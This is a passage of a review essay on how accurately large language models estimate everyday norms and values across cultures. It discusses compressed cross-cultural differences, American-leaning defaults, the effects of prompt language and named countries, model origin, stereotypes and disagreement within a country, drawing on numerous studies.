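Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, independently found compression in moral values. Given a moral questionnaire for 19 cultural contexts, models gave more uniform answers than people did. Larger models were not consistently better.

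Eriksson and colleagues also tested whether models can estimate how norms have changed. An earlier survey had covered 120 of the same scenarios in 26 of the societies between 2000 and 2003. The models estimated ratings for the present and for twenty years ago, and the researchers compared the estimated changes with the measured ones. Across scenarios, the correlation was 0.46 for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT-5, 0.23 for Claude and zero for GPT-5.4. GPT-5 and Claude were mostly right about one change, that headphones have become more acceptable. Without the ten headphone scenarios, their correlations were −0.08 and 0.01, although Gemini's was still 0.35.

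### Why models can still do well on American norms

According to the 90-society paper, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues found in a study published in 2026 that models estimate everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most human participants do. This seems to contradict the cross-cultural result.

A 2025 preprint by the same four researchers, *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, explains how they made such a comparison. They calculated how far each American's ratings were from the average American rating, and did the same for each model. On the scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 was off by an average of 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 participants. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were closer to the average rating than at least 98 per cent of participants. When the researchers rounded the models' answers to whole numbers,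 to match the participants' answers, these three models were closer than at least 96 per cent.

The participants had a different, and perhaps harder, task than the models. The models estimated the average rating, while the participants gave their own view. An American who thinks it is fine to eat on a bus, but knows that most others disagree, would count as inaccurate. The researchers argue that the comparison is fair because people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a norm they believe others share. That is plausible for laughing at a funeral, but less so when people know they are in a minority. The researchers suggest giving models and participants the same task in future.

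The models still did very well in the American study, which is compatible with the poor cross-cultural results because that study compared scenarios within one society. Suppose people in society E rate talking at a party 2.0, eating on a bus 0.5 and arguing in a library −2.0, while people in society F rate them 1.6, −0.5 and −1.8. A model that answers 1.8, 0 and −1.9 for both societies has a correlation of about 0.99 within each, but its answers don't show that people in E accept eating on a bus and people in F don't.

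In the 90-society results, the models' estimates had an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with people's ratings within a society, but the average was at most 0.33 across societies for a single scenario. Even a high score on a test confined to the United States can't show whether a model gets the differences between societies right.

The models' advantage over individual people also shrank outside the United States. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the comparison in all 90 societies, measuring each person against the average of everyone else in their society. In a typical society, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the average than 82 per cent of respondents, but the other three models beat only 46 to 58 per cent. Results for individual societies ranged from 2 to 99 per cent.

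Even the American estimates had some large errors. Participants rated reading in church at 6.4, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 was about four points too low. The researchers think the participants had hymn books and scripture in mind, while the models' estimates reflected someone reading a novel. The models' errors were also correlated with each other (0.29 to 0.60), so a second model would often repeat the first one's mistake.

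### Kissing, flirting and talking

In the 90-society study, accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. The table shows GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation for some behaviours, averaged over the ten situations, and how often people considered each one vulgar.

| Behaviour | Cross-cultural correlation | Vulgarity |
|---|---|---|
| Kissing | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Flirting | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Cursing | 0.42 | 0.46 |
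| Listening on headphones | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Arguing | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Bargaining | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Reading a newspaper | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Talking | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The vulgarity figures come from the survey, in which participants chose what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem. They could answer that it was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate or that it made no sense, or they could choose "other" or say that nobody would disapprove. Each figure is the share of participants who chose "vulgar", excluding those who gave either of the last two answers.

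All four models ranked the behaviours in much the same order. Societies differ more on some scenarios than on others, and larger differences are easier for a model to detect, but vulgarity still predicted higher accuracy after the researchers controlled for the size of these differences. The other two concerns did not predict higher accuracy in the same way.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences involving vulgarity, so the training text contains more about them. Travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public, but few mention how people feel about reading a newspaper in a restaurant.

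The researchers call this interpretation provisional because they had only 15 behaviours, and most of the pattern comes from three of them. Kissing, flirting and cursing score far higher for vulgarity than the other twelve, none of which exceeds 0.20. Among those twelve, the correlation between vulgarity and GPT-5's accuracy is only about 0.3. The result held when the researchers left out each behaviour in turn, but they did not leave out all three at once, so the finding may be mainly about sex and swearing.

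If models learn from what people write about a country, they may also learn its reputation. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), a study based on the European Social Survey, points out that naming a country can move a model's answers towards that country's measured attitudes or towards what people say about it. A match with the national average doesn't show which has happened. A country's reputation and its survey results may largely agree on kissing, but many countries may have no reputation when it comes to talking.

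### Are models better on richer societies?

Eriksson and colleagues found that models' errors tended to be smaller in more developed societies. They first removed any general tendency to rate a society too high or too low. They then compared each model's remaining error with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy, for the 85 of 90 societies where it was available. The correlations ranged from −0.52 for GPT-5.4 to −0.77 for Gemini. GPT-5's remaining error ranged from 0.60 to 1.34 points across societies.

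One possible explanation is that the training text contains more about rich countries, but the societies' ratings also differed in two ways that affect the error directly. The less developed societies tended to have more unusual norms, which are harder to guess from those of a typical society. Their average ratings also tended to differ less between the most and least acceptable scenarios.

The second difference matters because all four models exaggerated the contrast between scenarios. Within a society, their ratings varied 1.33 to 1.58 times as much as people's. Suppose a model's ratings run from −2 to 2 in every society, while people's average ratings run from −1.5 to 1.5 in one society and from −0.8 to 0.8 in another. The model will be off by 0.5 points at each end in the first society and by 1.2 points in the second, even if it ranks every scenario correctly in both.

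When the researchers accounted for both properties, most of the link with development disappeared. A small link remained for GPT-5 and Gemini, but for the other two models, the researchers could not distinguish any remaining link from chance. Development may still matter, because developed societies so often had widely spread ratings that the analysis could not cleanly separate the two.

Careless answers may also have contributed. About 15,600 of the survey's 25,422 participants passed its attention checks, and the pass rate varied widely between societies. People who click at random pull every average towards the middle of the scale, which would narrow the range of a society's ratings and make the model's error there look larger.

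The models were no better at identifying what sets Western societies apart than at identifying what sets other societies apart. For each society, Eriksson and colleagues measured how far its rating of a scenario departed from the average across societies, and how much of that departure a model reproduced. GPT-5 reproduced about 25 per cent for Western societies, 28 per cent for Latin American, 25 per cent for African and 38 per cent for Asian ones. All four models reproduced the most for Asian societies. Errors were smaller overall for Western societies, partly because a model can describe them fairly well without capturing anything distinctive about them.

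In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) compared models' estimates of moral values in 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies and particularly poor for the Middle East. This makes the gap less likely to be a quirk of one survey, though the study covers moral values rather than everyday norms.

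### Did the survey ask the wrong people?

The survey's participants were not representative of their countries. In the average society 70 per cent were students, and the average age was 28. If a model correctly described Brazilians in general, but the survey recorded what Brazilian students think, its correct answer would look like a mistake.

Eriksson and colleagues tested this in 54 societies that had enough students. The students' average ratings were almost identical to those of the full sample, with a correlation of 0.98 for the typical scenario. They also asked GPT-5 to estimate the ratings of "university students" in each society. This changed its answers considerably, but the cross-cultural correlation with the students' ratings rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

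The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the full sample were students, so the comparison was largely between students and themselves. It doesn't show how a sixty-year-old farmer in the same country would answer. The result with the new prompt is more convincing, since GPT-5's estimates were hardly any better when it was asked about the people who had actually answered.

The researchers also compared the survey with representative ones, the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The correlation between societies' scores was 0.85 for belief in God, 0.74 for views on gender equality, and 0.73 for views on divorce, abortion and homosexuality. The samples therefore reflect real differences between countries, at least in values. Everyday norms can't be checked directly in this way because no representative survey of them exists.

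The samples could bias the compression figure in either direction. Students may be more alike across countries than their grandparents are. If so, the real differences between societies are larger than those in the survey, and the models underestimate them by even more. But recruitment methods varied between the 125 survey sites, which could make societies look more different than they are, and the correction for chance doesn't remove differences of that kind.

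### Missing knowledge or a poor question?

Eriksson and colleagues list three possible reasons for the compression, but their data can't distinguish between them. The models may contain little information about individual societies. They may contain more than the prompt brought out. Or they may represent the differences roughly but convert them poorly into numbers on a scale.

A general habit of giving cautious numbers can't explain why the models made societies look too alike, since the same models exaggerated the differences between scenarios. The prompt seems to matter somewhat, because asking in the local language made the societies look less alike, though the models still understated the differences.

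Trouble with numbers could explain compression but not the low correlations. Multiplying all of Model X's estimates by 2.5 would make them perfect. Multiplying Model Z's by 2.5 would leave its correlation at 0.2 and increase its error, because the differences would be larger but still mostly between the wrong societies. The four real models are much closer to Model Z, except on kissing and flirting. For most other behaviours, they either lack the knowledge or need a different question to bring it out. One such question would list several societies and ask a model which is strictest about eating on a bus, which it could answer without giving a number.

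## Whose norms appear by default, and what do country and language prompts change?

Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is rude to eat on a bus may not name a country, but the model still has to answer by some standard. To find out whose, Eriksson and colleagues had their four models rate the 150 everyday scenarios again without specifying a society in the prompt. They compared each model's default ratings with its earlier estimates for each of the 90 societies.

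In three of the four models, the default answers were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and in the fourth, the United States came second. The distance was only 0.11 to 0.20 points on a scale five points wide, and Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were close too. When the researchers ranked the 90 sets of estimates by how close each was to the average of the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st. Its closeness to the default answers is therefore not explained by the models estimating it to be a typical society, which would put it near any middling answer.

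In the survey, however, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th, depending on the model, when the researchers ordered societies by how close people's ratings were to the default answers. Americans' ratings were closer than those of most societies, but not especially close. The default answers resemble the models' descriptions of American norms more than they resemble the norms Americans report.

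### Two versions of America

The distinction matters because a model's picture of American norms can differ from Americans' own views. In the earlier study of American norms, people rated reading in church as quite appropriate, while the models rated it far lower. If a model's default follows that picture, an American who asks about reading in church without naming a country will probably get an answer that most Americans would reject.

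General patterns in how the models rate behaviour may add to the mismatch. In the main test, all four models rated behaviour as less appropriate than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average, and their ratings varied more between scenarios than people's did. If the default answers follow the same patterns, they will tend to be closest to the surveyed societies whose ratings are strict and widely spread, whatever their culture.

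A study that compares a model only with itself can't detect any of this. Liu and colleagues made such a comparison in their film-plot study, where they asked GPT-4o to rate the accuracy of 20 rules of thumb from each country on a scale of 1 to 5. The model rated each rule 30 times with no culture named and 30 times as someone with a given cultural background. They then calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of ratings.

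This score measures how much more mixed the ratings become when the two sets are pooled. It equals

*H*(pooled) − ½ [*H*(default) + *H*(in role)],

where *H* is the entropy of a set of ratings, which is 0 when they are all the same and grows as they spread over the scale. If both sets contain the same mixture, pooling them changes nothing and the divergence is 0. If they have no rating in common, it reaches its maximum, which is 1 in a common version of the score.

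Suppose the default ratings of a rule are 80 per cent 4s and 20 per cent 5s. If the model's ratings as an American are 40 per cent 4s and 60 per cent 5s, the divergence is about 0.12. If its ratings as a Chinese person are 15 per cent 4s and 85 per cent 5s, it is about 0.33. Liu and colleagues found these same average scores for the two countries, as well as 0.20 for Iran and 0.24 for India.

GPT-4o's default answers were closest to those it gave as an American and furthest from those it gave as a Chinese person. The 0.33 includes no ratings from Chinese people, so a model that exaggerated how different they are would also get a high score, even if its default suited them well. The score also doesn't account for the order of the ratings, so a move from 4 to 5 counts as much as a move from 1 to 5. Each country's score seems to be based on its own 20 rules, so the American rules may just have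 been less divisive.

### Which country do models pick?

Another way to look for a default is to make the model choose a country. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) put 1,320 questions to eight models in 24 languages. The questions cover 66 subjects, from legends to commodity markets, and were written with help from GPT-5.1. A typical one asks what values shape family life in a region or place, and ends "Choose yourself the place." GPT-4o mini extracted the places named in each answer, and was right in 98 per cent of the 264 cases the researchers checked.

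Models mostly picked a country where the language of the question is official. The table shows how often they did so, and how often they mentioned three countries when answering questions in other languages. The figures for those three countries leave out, for example, mentions of the United States in answers to English questions.

| Model | Country of the language (%) | Japan | United States | China |
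|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78 | 811 | 944 | 237 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 1,493 | 1,493 | 473 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65 | 1,601 | 1,200 | 560 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 2,701 | 1,074 | 524 |
| Command R | 43 | 936 | 2,064 | 512 |
| Magistral Small | 73 | 1,754 | 1,254 | 560 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71 | 1,861 | 483 | 434 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69 | 2,104 | 1,006 | 608 |

Japan led in five models and the United States in two, with one tie. But this way of counting favours Japan, because it excludes mentions of the United States in English answers while keeping Japan's 2,893. Across the 22 languages that are official in neither country, Japan's lead shrinks to 10,368 mentions against 8,782 for the United States, and each country leads in 11 languages. Without Chinese and Russian, the two countries are almost level.

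Even so, Japan got nearly as many mentions in English as all the countries where English is an official language combined. It ranked first or second in every subject except politics and history.

Responses in languages with little text on the web mentioned fewer countries. In Assamese, 83 per cent of references were to the language's own country, compared with 31 per cent in English. The rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and the number of countries mentioned was 0.84.

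### The effect of instruction tuning

To find out where the preference for Japan and the United States comes from, the team compared eight open models before and after instruction tuning, in English only. They again used entropy, this time scaled so that 1 means a model mentions all countries equally often. Tuning lowered entropy in seven of the eight models, for example from 0.81 to 0.63 in Mistral 7B. In Gemma 2 9B, it rose from 0.70 to 0.71. Most tuned models named more countries than before but concentrated more of their answers on Japan and the United States.

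OLMo is a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions, and these show that most of the change came when the developers trained the model on examples of good responses. That step lowered the entropy of OLMo 2 32B from 0.77 to 0.65, and later tuning raised it only to 0.71. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that the preference comes mainly from these examples rather than the original training text. They didn't examine the examples, so it's unclear whether these contain a lot about Japan or merely train the model to give a safe, appealing answer.

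*Location Not Found* (2026) also compared open models before and after tuning, and found that every model family leaned more towards the United States afterwards. Larger models leaned more than smaller ones. Both studies found that tuning narrows the default, but only the first found that it also favours Japan.

### Is the default Western?

Models' frequent choice of Japan doesn't contradict the claim that they answer as Westerners by default, because picking a country doesn't mean adopting its norms.

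A person in Amsterdam or Chicago who has to name an interesting food culture may well choose Japan, and will describe it as an outsider. The test shows which countries models talk about when they have to choose one, while the everyday-norms ratings show which standards models apply when they don't have to choose a country.

Instructing a model to choose a place probably affects its answer too. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) compared 22 countries using prompts that didn't specify a culture, and found that models defaulted overwhelmingly to English-speaking countries.

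The results rule out a single Western default for every task. When models choose a subject, the language of the question has the most influence, followed by a general preference for Japan and the United States. When they rate behaviour, their ratings most closely match how they themselves describe the United States. In surveys of values, Japan is among the countries whose people answer most like the models.

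### Naming a country

Researchers have tried to move models away from their default answers by naming a country in the prompt, which is called cultural prompting. Durmus and colleagues (2023), at the AI company Anthropic, gave a model questions from international surveys. With no country named, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries. Tao and colleagues (2024) asked five GPT models ten questions from the World Values Survey and found that their default answers were close to those of people in English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. In both studies, naming a country could bring the answers closer to that country's, but Tao and colleagues found that it sometimes moved them further away.

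Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), who review this work in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, ran a much larger test. They put 63 questions from two values surveys to ten models in 11 languages, each paired with one country. They used four kinds of prompt:

- the question in the local language, with nothing added
- the question in the local language, to be answered as a human
- the question in the local language, to be answered as a person of a given nationality
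- the question in English, to be answered as a person of that nationality

With 12 runs of each combination, this produced 332,640 responses.

The researchers had to drop the first kind of prompt from most of their analysis because models kept switching between answering as people and answering as software. When asked how important leisure is, GPT-4 sometimes output "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", with the explanation that an artificial intelligence doesn't need leisure. A study that averaged such answers and called the result the model's default values would be mixing answers given as a person with answers given as software.

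For each of 23 questions from the World Values Survey, the researchers then calculated the correlation across cultures between the models' answers and people's. The correlation averaged 0.23 when only the language changed, 0.38 when the prompt also named the nationality, and 0.44 when an English prompt named the nationality. It was highest for the importance of religion and the acceptability of casual sex and sex before marriage. This fits the everyday-norms results, where models did best on kissing and flirting.

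They also correlated the whole pattern of answers with each country's. The next table shows the results for seven of the countries. Its last column shows how well the same answers, given in English under the named nationality, matched Americans' answers.

| Country | Local language only | Nationality named, local language | Nationality named, English | Match with Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
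| Netherlands | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Japan | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| China | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Iran | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

Naming a nationality usually brought the models' answers closer to those of people from that country, but seldom overcame the default. When the models answered in English as an Indian person, their answers matched those of Americans far better than those of Indians (0.72 against 0.20). The match with Indians was slightly worse than when the models simply answered in Hindi.

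Only the Arab prompts moved the models well away from their usual pattern, but not specifically towards Egypt. When the models answered in English as an Arab person, their answers matched Iranians at 0.67 and Turks at 0.62, compared with 0.48 for Egyptians. Egypt's survey left out four of the questions and Iran's left out two, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, the models seem to have moved towards a generally more traditional society.

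Unless the prompt named an Arab nationality, the models' answers were on average closest to those of people in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. Japanese people answer these questions much as people in the other three countries do, so "rich and secular" describes the group better than "Western".

The languages that developers concentrate on don't explain the pattern. Meta had officially tuned its Llama model for only four of the 11 languages (English, German, Hindi and Portuguese), but the model matched the Dutch and the Japanese much better than it matched Indians and Brazilians.

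A high correlation can also hide large differences in the answers. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), Americans rated homosexuality at 6.50 on average. The models rated it at 9.93 when the prompt targeted the United States, which is higher than the 9.03 given by the Dutch, the most accepting of the people surveyed. When the prompt targeted Iran, the models' average was 7.75, compared with 1.60 among Iranians. When answering for the United States, the models put protecting the environment ahead of economic growth 98 per cent of the time, a choice that fewer than half of Americans made.

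Naming the United States in a prompt can move a model's answers further from those of Americans. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured the distance between DeepSeek-V3.1's survey answers and those of people in six countries. With no country named, the distance to the United States was 52, by far the smallest of the six. When the prompt described the model as an average person from the United States, that distance rose to 98.

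The Japanese version of this prompt cut the distance to Japan from 252 to 98. The Iranian version cut the distance to Iran only from 154 to 126. DeepSeek's answers were closer to Iranians' when it answered as an Indian, which cut the distance to Iran to 78.

### Asking in the local language

A model can have information about a country and still not use it when asked a question in that country's language. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example. When the researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", which is the usual colour there.

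Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that changing the prompt language altered the models' answers almost as much as naming a nationality in English did. They measured the variation between countries as the standard deviation divided by the mean, which averaged 0.16 for language alone, 0.18 for nationality and 0.21 for people. But the variation due to language corresponded much less closely to how people differ across countries, with a cross-cultural correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.44 for nationality. Answers to prompts in Russian matched Russians' answers less well than answers to prompts aimed at other countries did.

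Some of the variation may come from translation. The English version of the World Values Survey has an item on "having casual sex", but the German version refers to frequently changing partners and the Arabic version to sex outside marriage. A model's answers in German and Arabic may therefore differ because the questions differ.

Combining the local language with a named nationality was not consistently better than naming the nationality in English. It did better for China and India but worse for Egypt. An earlier study of ChatGPT, which Bulté and Rigouts Terryn cite, found the local language more effective.

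Eriksson and colleagues tested how prompt language affects the everyday norms that models report, using 30 scenarios in 16 societies and the original survey's translations. Prompting in the local language reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.11 points and raised the cross-cultural correlation by 0.04 to 0.12, depending on the model. It also moved the models' compression 22 to 69 per cent of the way to 1, so a model with a compression of 0.5 in English would reach 0.61 to 0.85.

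More variation isn't necessarily more accurate, so the researchers checked by asking about four societies in each of four languages. In two of the four models, the extra variation followed the differences in the survey more closely than the English answers did, but in the other two it didn't.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia provided an especially clean test because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. A model can rate two societies differently just because the wording differs between their languages, but here only the country's name differed. None of the four models reproduced the difference that the survey had found, in either Arabic or English. Arabic may have brought the answers closer to Arab norms in general, but it did not help the models distinguish one Arab society from another.

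The prompt's language can also shift models' answers in different directions. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), three models responded to personal dilemmas from people in ten countries. Naming the country had a large effect on all three. Switching to the local language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, while GPT-5.4's stayed much the same.

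Language had a much larger effect in the taarof scenes, where DeepSeek V3 gave the expected reply almost twice as often in Persian as in English. In those scenes the model could continue a familiar kind of Persian conversation, but it has no such pattern to follow when giving a rating on a numerical scale. Prompting in a culture's language may therefore help a model imitate that culture's conversations more than it helps the model show knowledge of its norms, though nobody has compared the two on the same norms.

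### Does it matter where the model was built?

If developers pass on their own country's norms, Chinese models should default to more Chinese norms. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested this with two DeepSeek models from China and four GPT models from the United States. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

The researchers used a survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism. Each model completed it 20 times under each of six prompts, which were in English or Chinese and named no country, the United States or China. The researchers measured a model's distance from a country by adding up the differences between their scores on the six dimensions, and they called a total of 90 or less strong alignment.

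Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China under all six prompts. In English with no country named, their distances to the United States were 68.5 and 76.25, both smaller than any GPT model's. GPT-4, an American model, was the only one closer to China than to the United States under that prompt.

The averages for all six models also show how language and country prompts interact:

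| Distance measured | Prompt in English | Prompt in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| To China, no country named | 225 | 191 |
| To China, China named | 158 | 177 |
| To the United States, no country named | 109 | 145 |
| To the United States, United States named | 114 | 143 |

Naming China in an English prompt brought the models closer to China than prompting in Chinese did, with or without naming China. Naming the United States in an English prompt made the match with Americans slightly worse. Luther and Brown attribute this to the models already matching Americans so closely that they had little room to improve.

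The distances are open to a serious objection, because Hofstede's method adds a constant to each dimension and the constants behind the published country scores are not public. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn therefore consider it impossible to compare a model's absolute scores with a country's. Luther and Brown chose constants that placed their results between 0 and 100, or centred them on 50. Other constants could have moved all six models towards China or away from it. This weakens the claim that DeepSeek is closer to the United States more than it weakens the finding that DeepSeek and GPT-5 have similar scores.

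The World Values Survey questions don't have this problem, and Bulté and Rigouts Terryn also found little effect of a model's origin on those questions. DeepSeek and Qwen, from China, and Mistral, from France, aligned with the same four countries as the American models. The Chinese models did not show a consistent preference for China when they had to pick a country. DeepSeek mentioned China more often than any other model, but Qwen mentioned it less often than Claude or Llama.

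A model's origin may matter more in politics. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn cite a 2024 study by Buyl and colleagues that did find Western models closer to Western values than Chinese models were, based on how the models judged political figures.

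## Do the descriptions carry stereotypes and hide disagreement?

Models answering as Americans almost always put the environment ahead of economic growth, although Americans are split on the question. These answers make a divided country look nearly unanimous. Like many stereotypes, they also attribute to a whole group a view that only some of its members hold.

### Written norms and predicted ratings

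In their film-plot study, Liu and colleagues also asked people from each culture whether each rule of thumb reinforced a stereotype about their culture. They said no for most rules, but said yes more often for rules written by people than for those written by GPT-4o. The difference was 0.11 on a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), or about one extra "yes" in every nine ratings.

The researchers then reversed the task and asked GPT-4o to estimate how people with a given background would rate the accuracy of 338 rules on a scale of 1 to 5. These were the quarter of each culture's rules that raters had most often called stereotypes, plus a few the researchers added by hand.

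Stereotypes appeared again this time. For "It is not encouraged to live alone as a young bachelor", GPT-4o predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree and that Americans would strongly disagree, but the Iranian raters were divided.

### "It is bad to work all of the time"

The researchers added this rule by hand because its opposite is a stereotype about China. When the prompt named no culture, GPT-4o predicted strong agreement. When it had to predict Chinese ratings, its most likely answer was "disagree", although the Chinese raters agreed moderately. Its predictions for the other countries varied, but none leaned as heavily towards disagreement.

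Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o assumes most Chinese people are fine with working all the time. They point out that many younger people in China have pushed back against "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week.

A low rating can be read another way, because the prompt was to rate how accurately the rule reflects "social norms and practices" in China. An engineer in Shenzhen who hates 996 might still give the rule a 2, since many employers do the opposite. So a low rating may describe what people do without implying that they approve of it.

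This can't fully explain the gap between GPT-4o and the Chinese raters, because both answered nearly the same question. But the comparison relies on a few of the study's 14 Chinese raters, all of whom lived in North America. The raters also judged each rule in the context of a film plot, while GPT-4o was given only the rule.

### Hidden bias or a different question?

Liu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's biases are "hidden, not removed". In their view, preference tuning teaches a model not to write offensive text but leaves the underlying associations in place, and these reappear when the model only has to give a number.

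Alternatively, GPT-4o may have responded differently because the tasks were different. In the writing task, it had to describe only the basics of right and wrong, so it had little reason to mention where bachelors live. In the rating task, it had to predict how a group would respond to rules that people had already identified as stereotypes. Someone with no prejudice could avoid stereotypes in the first task and still predict agreement with them in the second.

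Some of those predictions were also correct, which makes them poor evidence of bias. GPT-4o predicted that Indians would strongly agree that it is commendable to marry within one's own religion, and the Indian raters did, even though they considered the rule highly stereotypical.

GPT-4o's errors would be better evidence of a hidden bias. If it has one, its wrong predictions should lean towards the stereotype more often than chance would explain. The bachelor and overwork predictions do lean that way, but Liu and colleagues present only four rules in detail and give no overall error rate for the 338. They could also have compared a model before and after tuning, since their explanation implies that the untuned version would write more stereotypes. The study gives some reason to think that GPT-4o exaggerates well-known cultural differences, but it can't show how tuning affected its stereotypes.

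### Specific norms are more often stereotypes

Across all the rules, ratings of culture-specificity and stereotyping had a correlation of 0.46, so differences in one account for about a fifth of the variation in the other (0.46² ≈ 0.21). Rules can therefore be specific without being stereotypes, but GPT-4o's low stereotype score may partly reflect rules that aren't specific to any culture. "It is disgraceful to kill a child" can't stereotype Iranians, because it is just as true of everyone else, and a model could get a perfect score on stereotyping by writing only rules like that.

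A rule can be both accurate and a stereotype. All five Indian raters gave "It is traditional to get an arranged marriage" the top score for accuracy, and all five called it a stereotype. The Chinese raters did the same with "It is important to study hard in school". Both groups may have objected less to the content than to seeing their culture represented by what outsiders always mention.

A dialogue from Nguyen and colleagues shows how a preference for specific answers can encourage stereotypes. They tested whether chatbots write better conversations when the prompt includes statements from their MANGO collection. In one scene, a Tunisian visitor wants to spend his birthday enjoying the nightlife in Shibuya, Tokyo. Without an added statement, GPT-3.5 wrote that his Japanese friend agreed. When the prompt included a statement that birthdays in Japan involve symbolic rituals and traditional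 ceremonies, the friend suggested a shrine visit and a fortune-telling ritual first.

All three judges preferred the second version overall. It is more specific, but it turns Hiroshi into a guide to traditional Japan on a night when his friend wanted to go out. The judges probably weren't Japanese, since most workers on the platform come from the United States and India.

### Disagreement about one's own country

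A rule such as "It is not encouraged to live alone as a young bachelor" doesn't show that Iranian raters disagreed about it. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) studied this kind of disagreement in *Whose Norms?* using PACT, a set of scenarios in which a cultural norm conflicts with what somebody wants. In one scenario, a guest in Brazil can accept a coffee, as hospitality requires, or decline it to avoid caffeine late in the day.

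The study recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and used 63 scenarios. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate. The table shows how their answers depended on where the scenario took place. Agreement is the share of people who chose the more popular option.

| Setting | Would follow the norm (%) | Called following it appropriate (%) | Agreement (%) |
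|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 66.0 | 69.3 | 80–81 |
| Nearby country | 74.5 | 77.7 | 89–91 |
| Distant country | 79.3 | 73.9 | 88–89 |

People agreed least about their own country. Their 80 per cent agreement is lower than it sounds, because this measure can't fall below 50 per cent and small groups push it up. Individual results such as 20, 60 and 83.3 per cent suggest that many groups had only five or six people. If five people answered by tossing coins, the measure would average 69 per cent.

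Borah and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes norms feel negotiable. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told participants which option followed the local custom. A Brazilian who knows nothing about visiting homes in Afghanistan has little basis for questioning that label, so some of the agreement about foreign countries may reflect shared ignorance.

The answers about participants' own countries are more informative. In 31 per cent of those judgements, people said most others would not favour the option presented as their own country's norm. Some of these norms may be contested, and others may be inaccurate.

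In the coffee scenario, only 20 per cent of the Brazilians would accept the cup themselves, but 80 per cent said that accepting was appropriate. They resemble the landlords who would rent to unmarried couples but thought that many other landlords wouldn't. If a model reports that Brazilians consider it polite to accept coffee, its description is accurate about what they expect of one another but leaves out what most of this small group would do.

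### Matching the majority but not the spread

The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.4-mini and five small open models. The models often chose the option that most people had chosen, but matching the majority can hide large errors. Suppose 95 of 100 people follow the norm in one scenario and 55 do in another. A model that always recommends the norm matches the majority both times, although it misrepresents five people in the first scenario and 45 in the second.

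Qwen came close to doing this. With no persona in the prompt, it rated the norm appropriate in about 97 per cent of scenarios. It matched the majority well, but of the six models it was furthest from the proportions of people who considered the norm appropriate.

Borah and colleagues also tested whether models vary more on the scenarios that divide people. They had each model answer as participants of different countries, ages and genders, and measured how much its answers agreed. The highest correlation between this agreement and agreement among people was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. When asked what was appropriate, the models' personas gave the same answer 96 per cent of the time.

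The software always picked the model's most likely answer, which removed some of the variation the researchers were looking for. If a model gave the norm a probability of 0.7 under all 20 personas, it would recommend the norm all 20 times, and the results would not show its uncertainty. The test therefore shows that changing the persona does not reproduce human disagreement, but the models may still contain information about which norms people dispute.

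### How much do people in one country differ?

Survey research suggests that differences within countries are usually larger than differences between them. According to *A New Way to Look at the Data*, earlier studies of values and personality traits found 9 to 15 times as much variability within countries as between them. If variability means variance, country accounts for only 6 to 10 per cent of the total, and two people from different countries would typically differ 3 to 5 per cent more than two people from the same country.

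*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* similarly reports that, in most cases, the examples people gave of a value differed more within countries than between them.

A norm exists only where people share expectations, so norms may vary less within a country than values do. But the people who share a norm may all live in one region. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people in each of five Indian regions about everyday practices, such as the usual gift for new parents. The answer was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, and clothes in the east and west.

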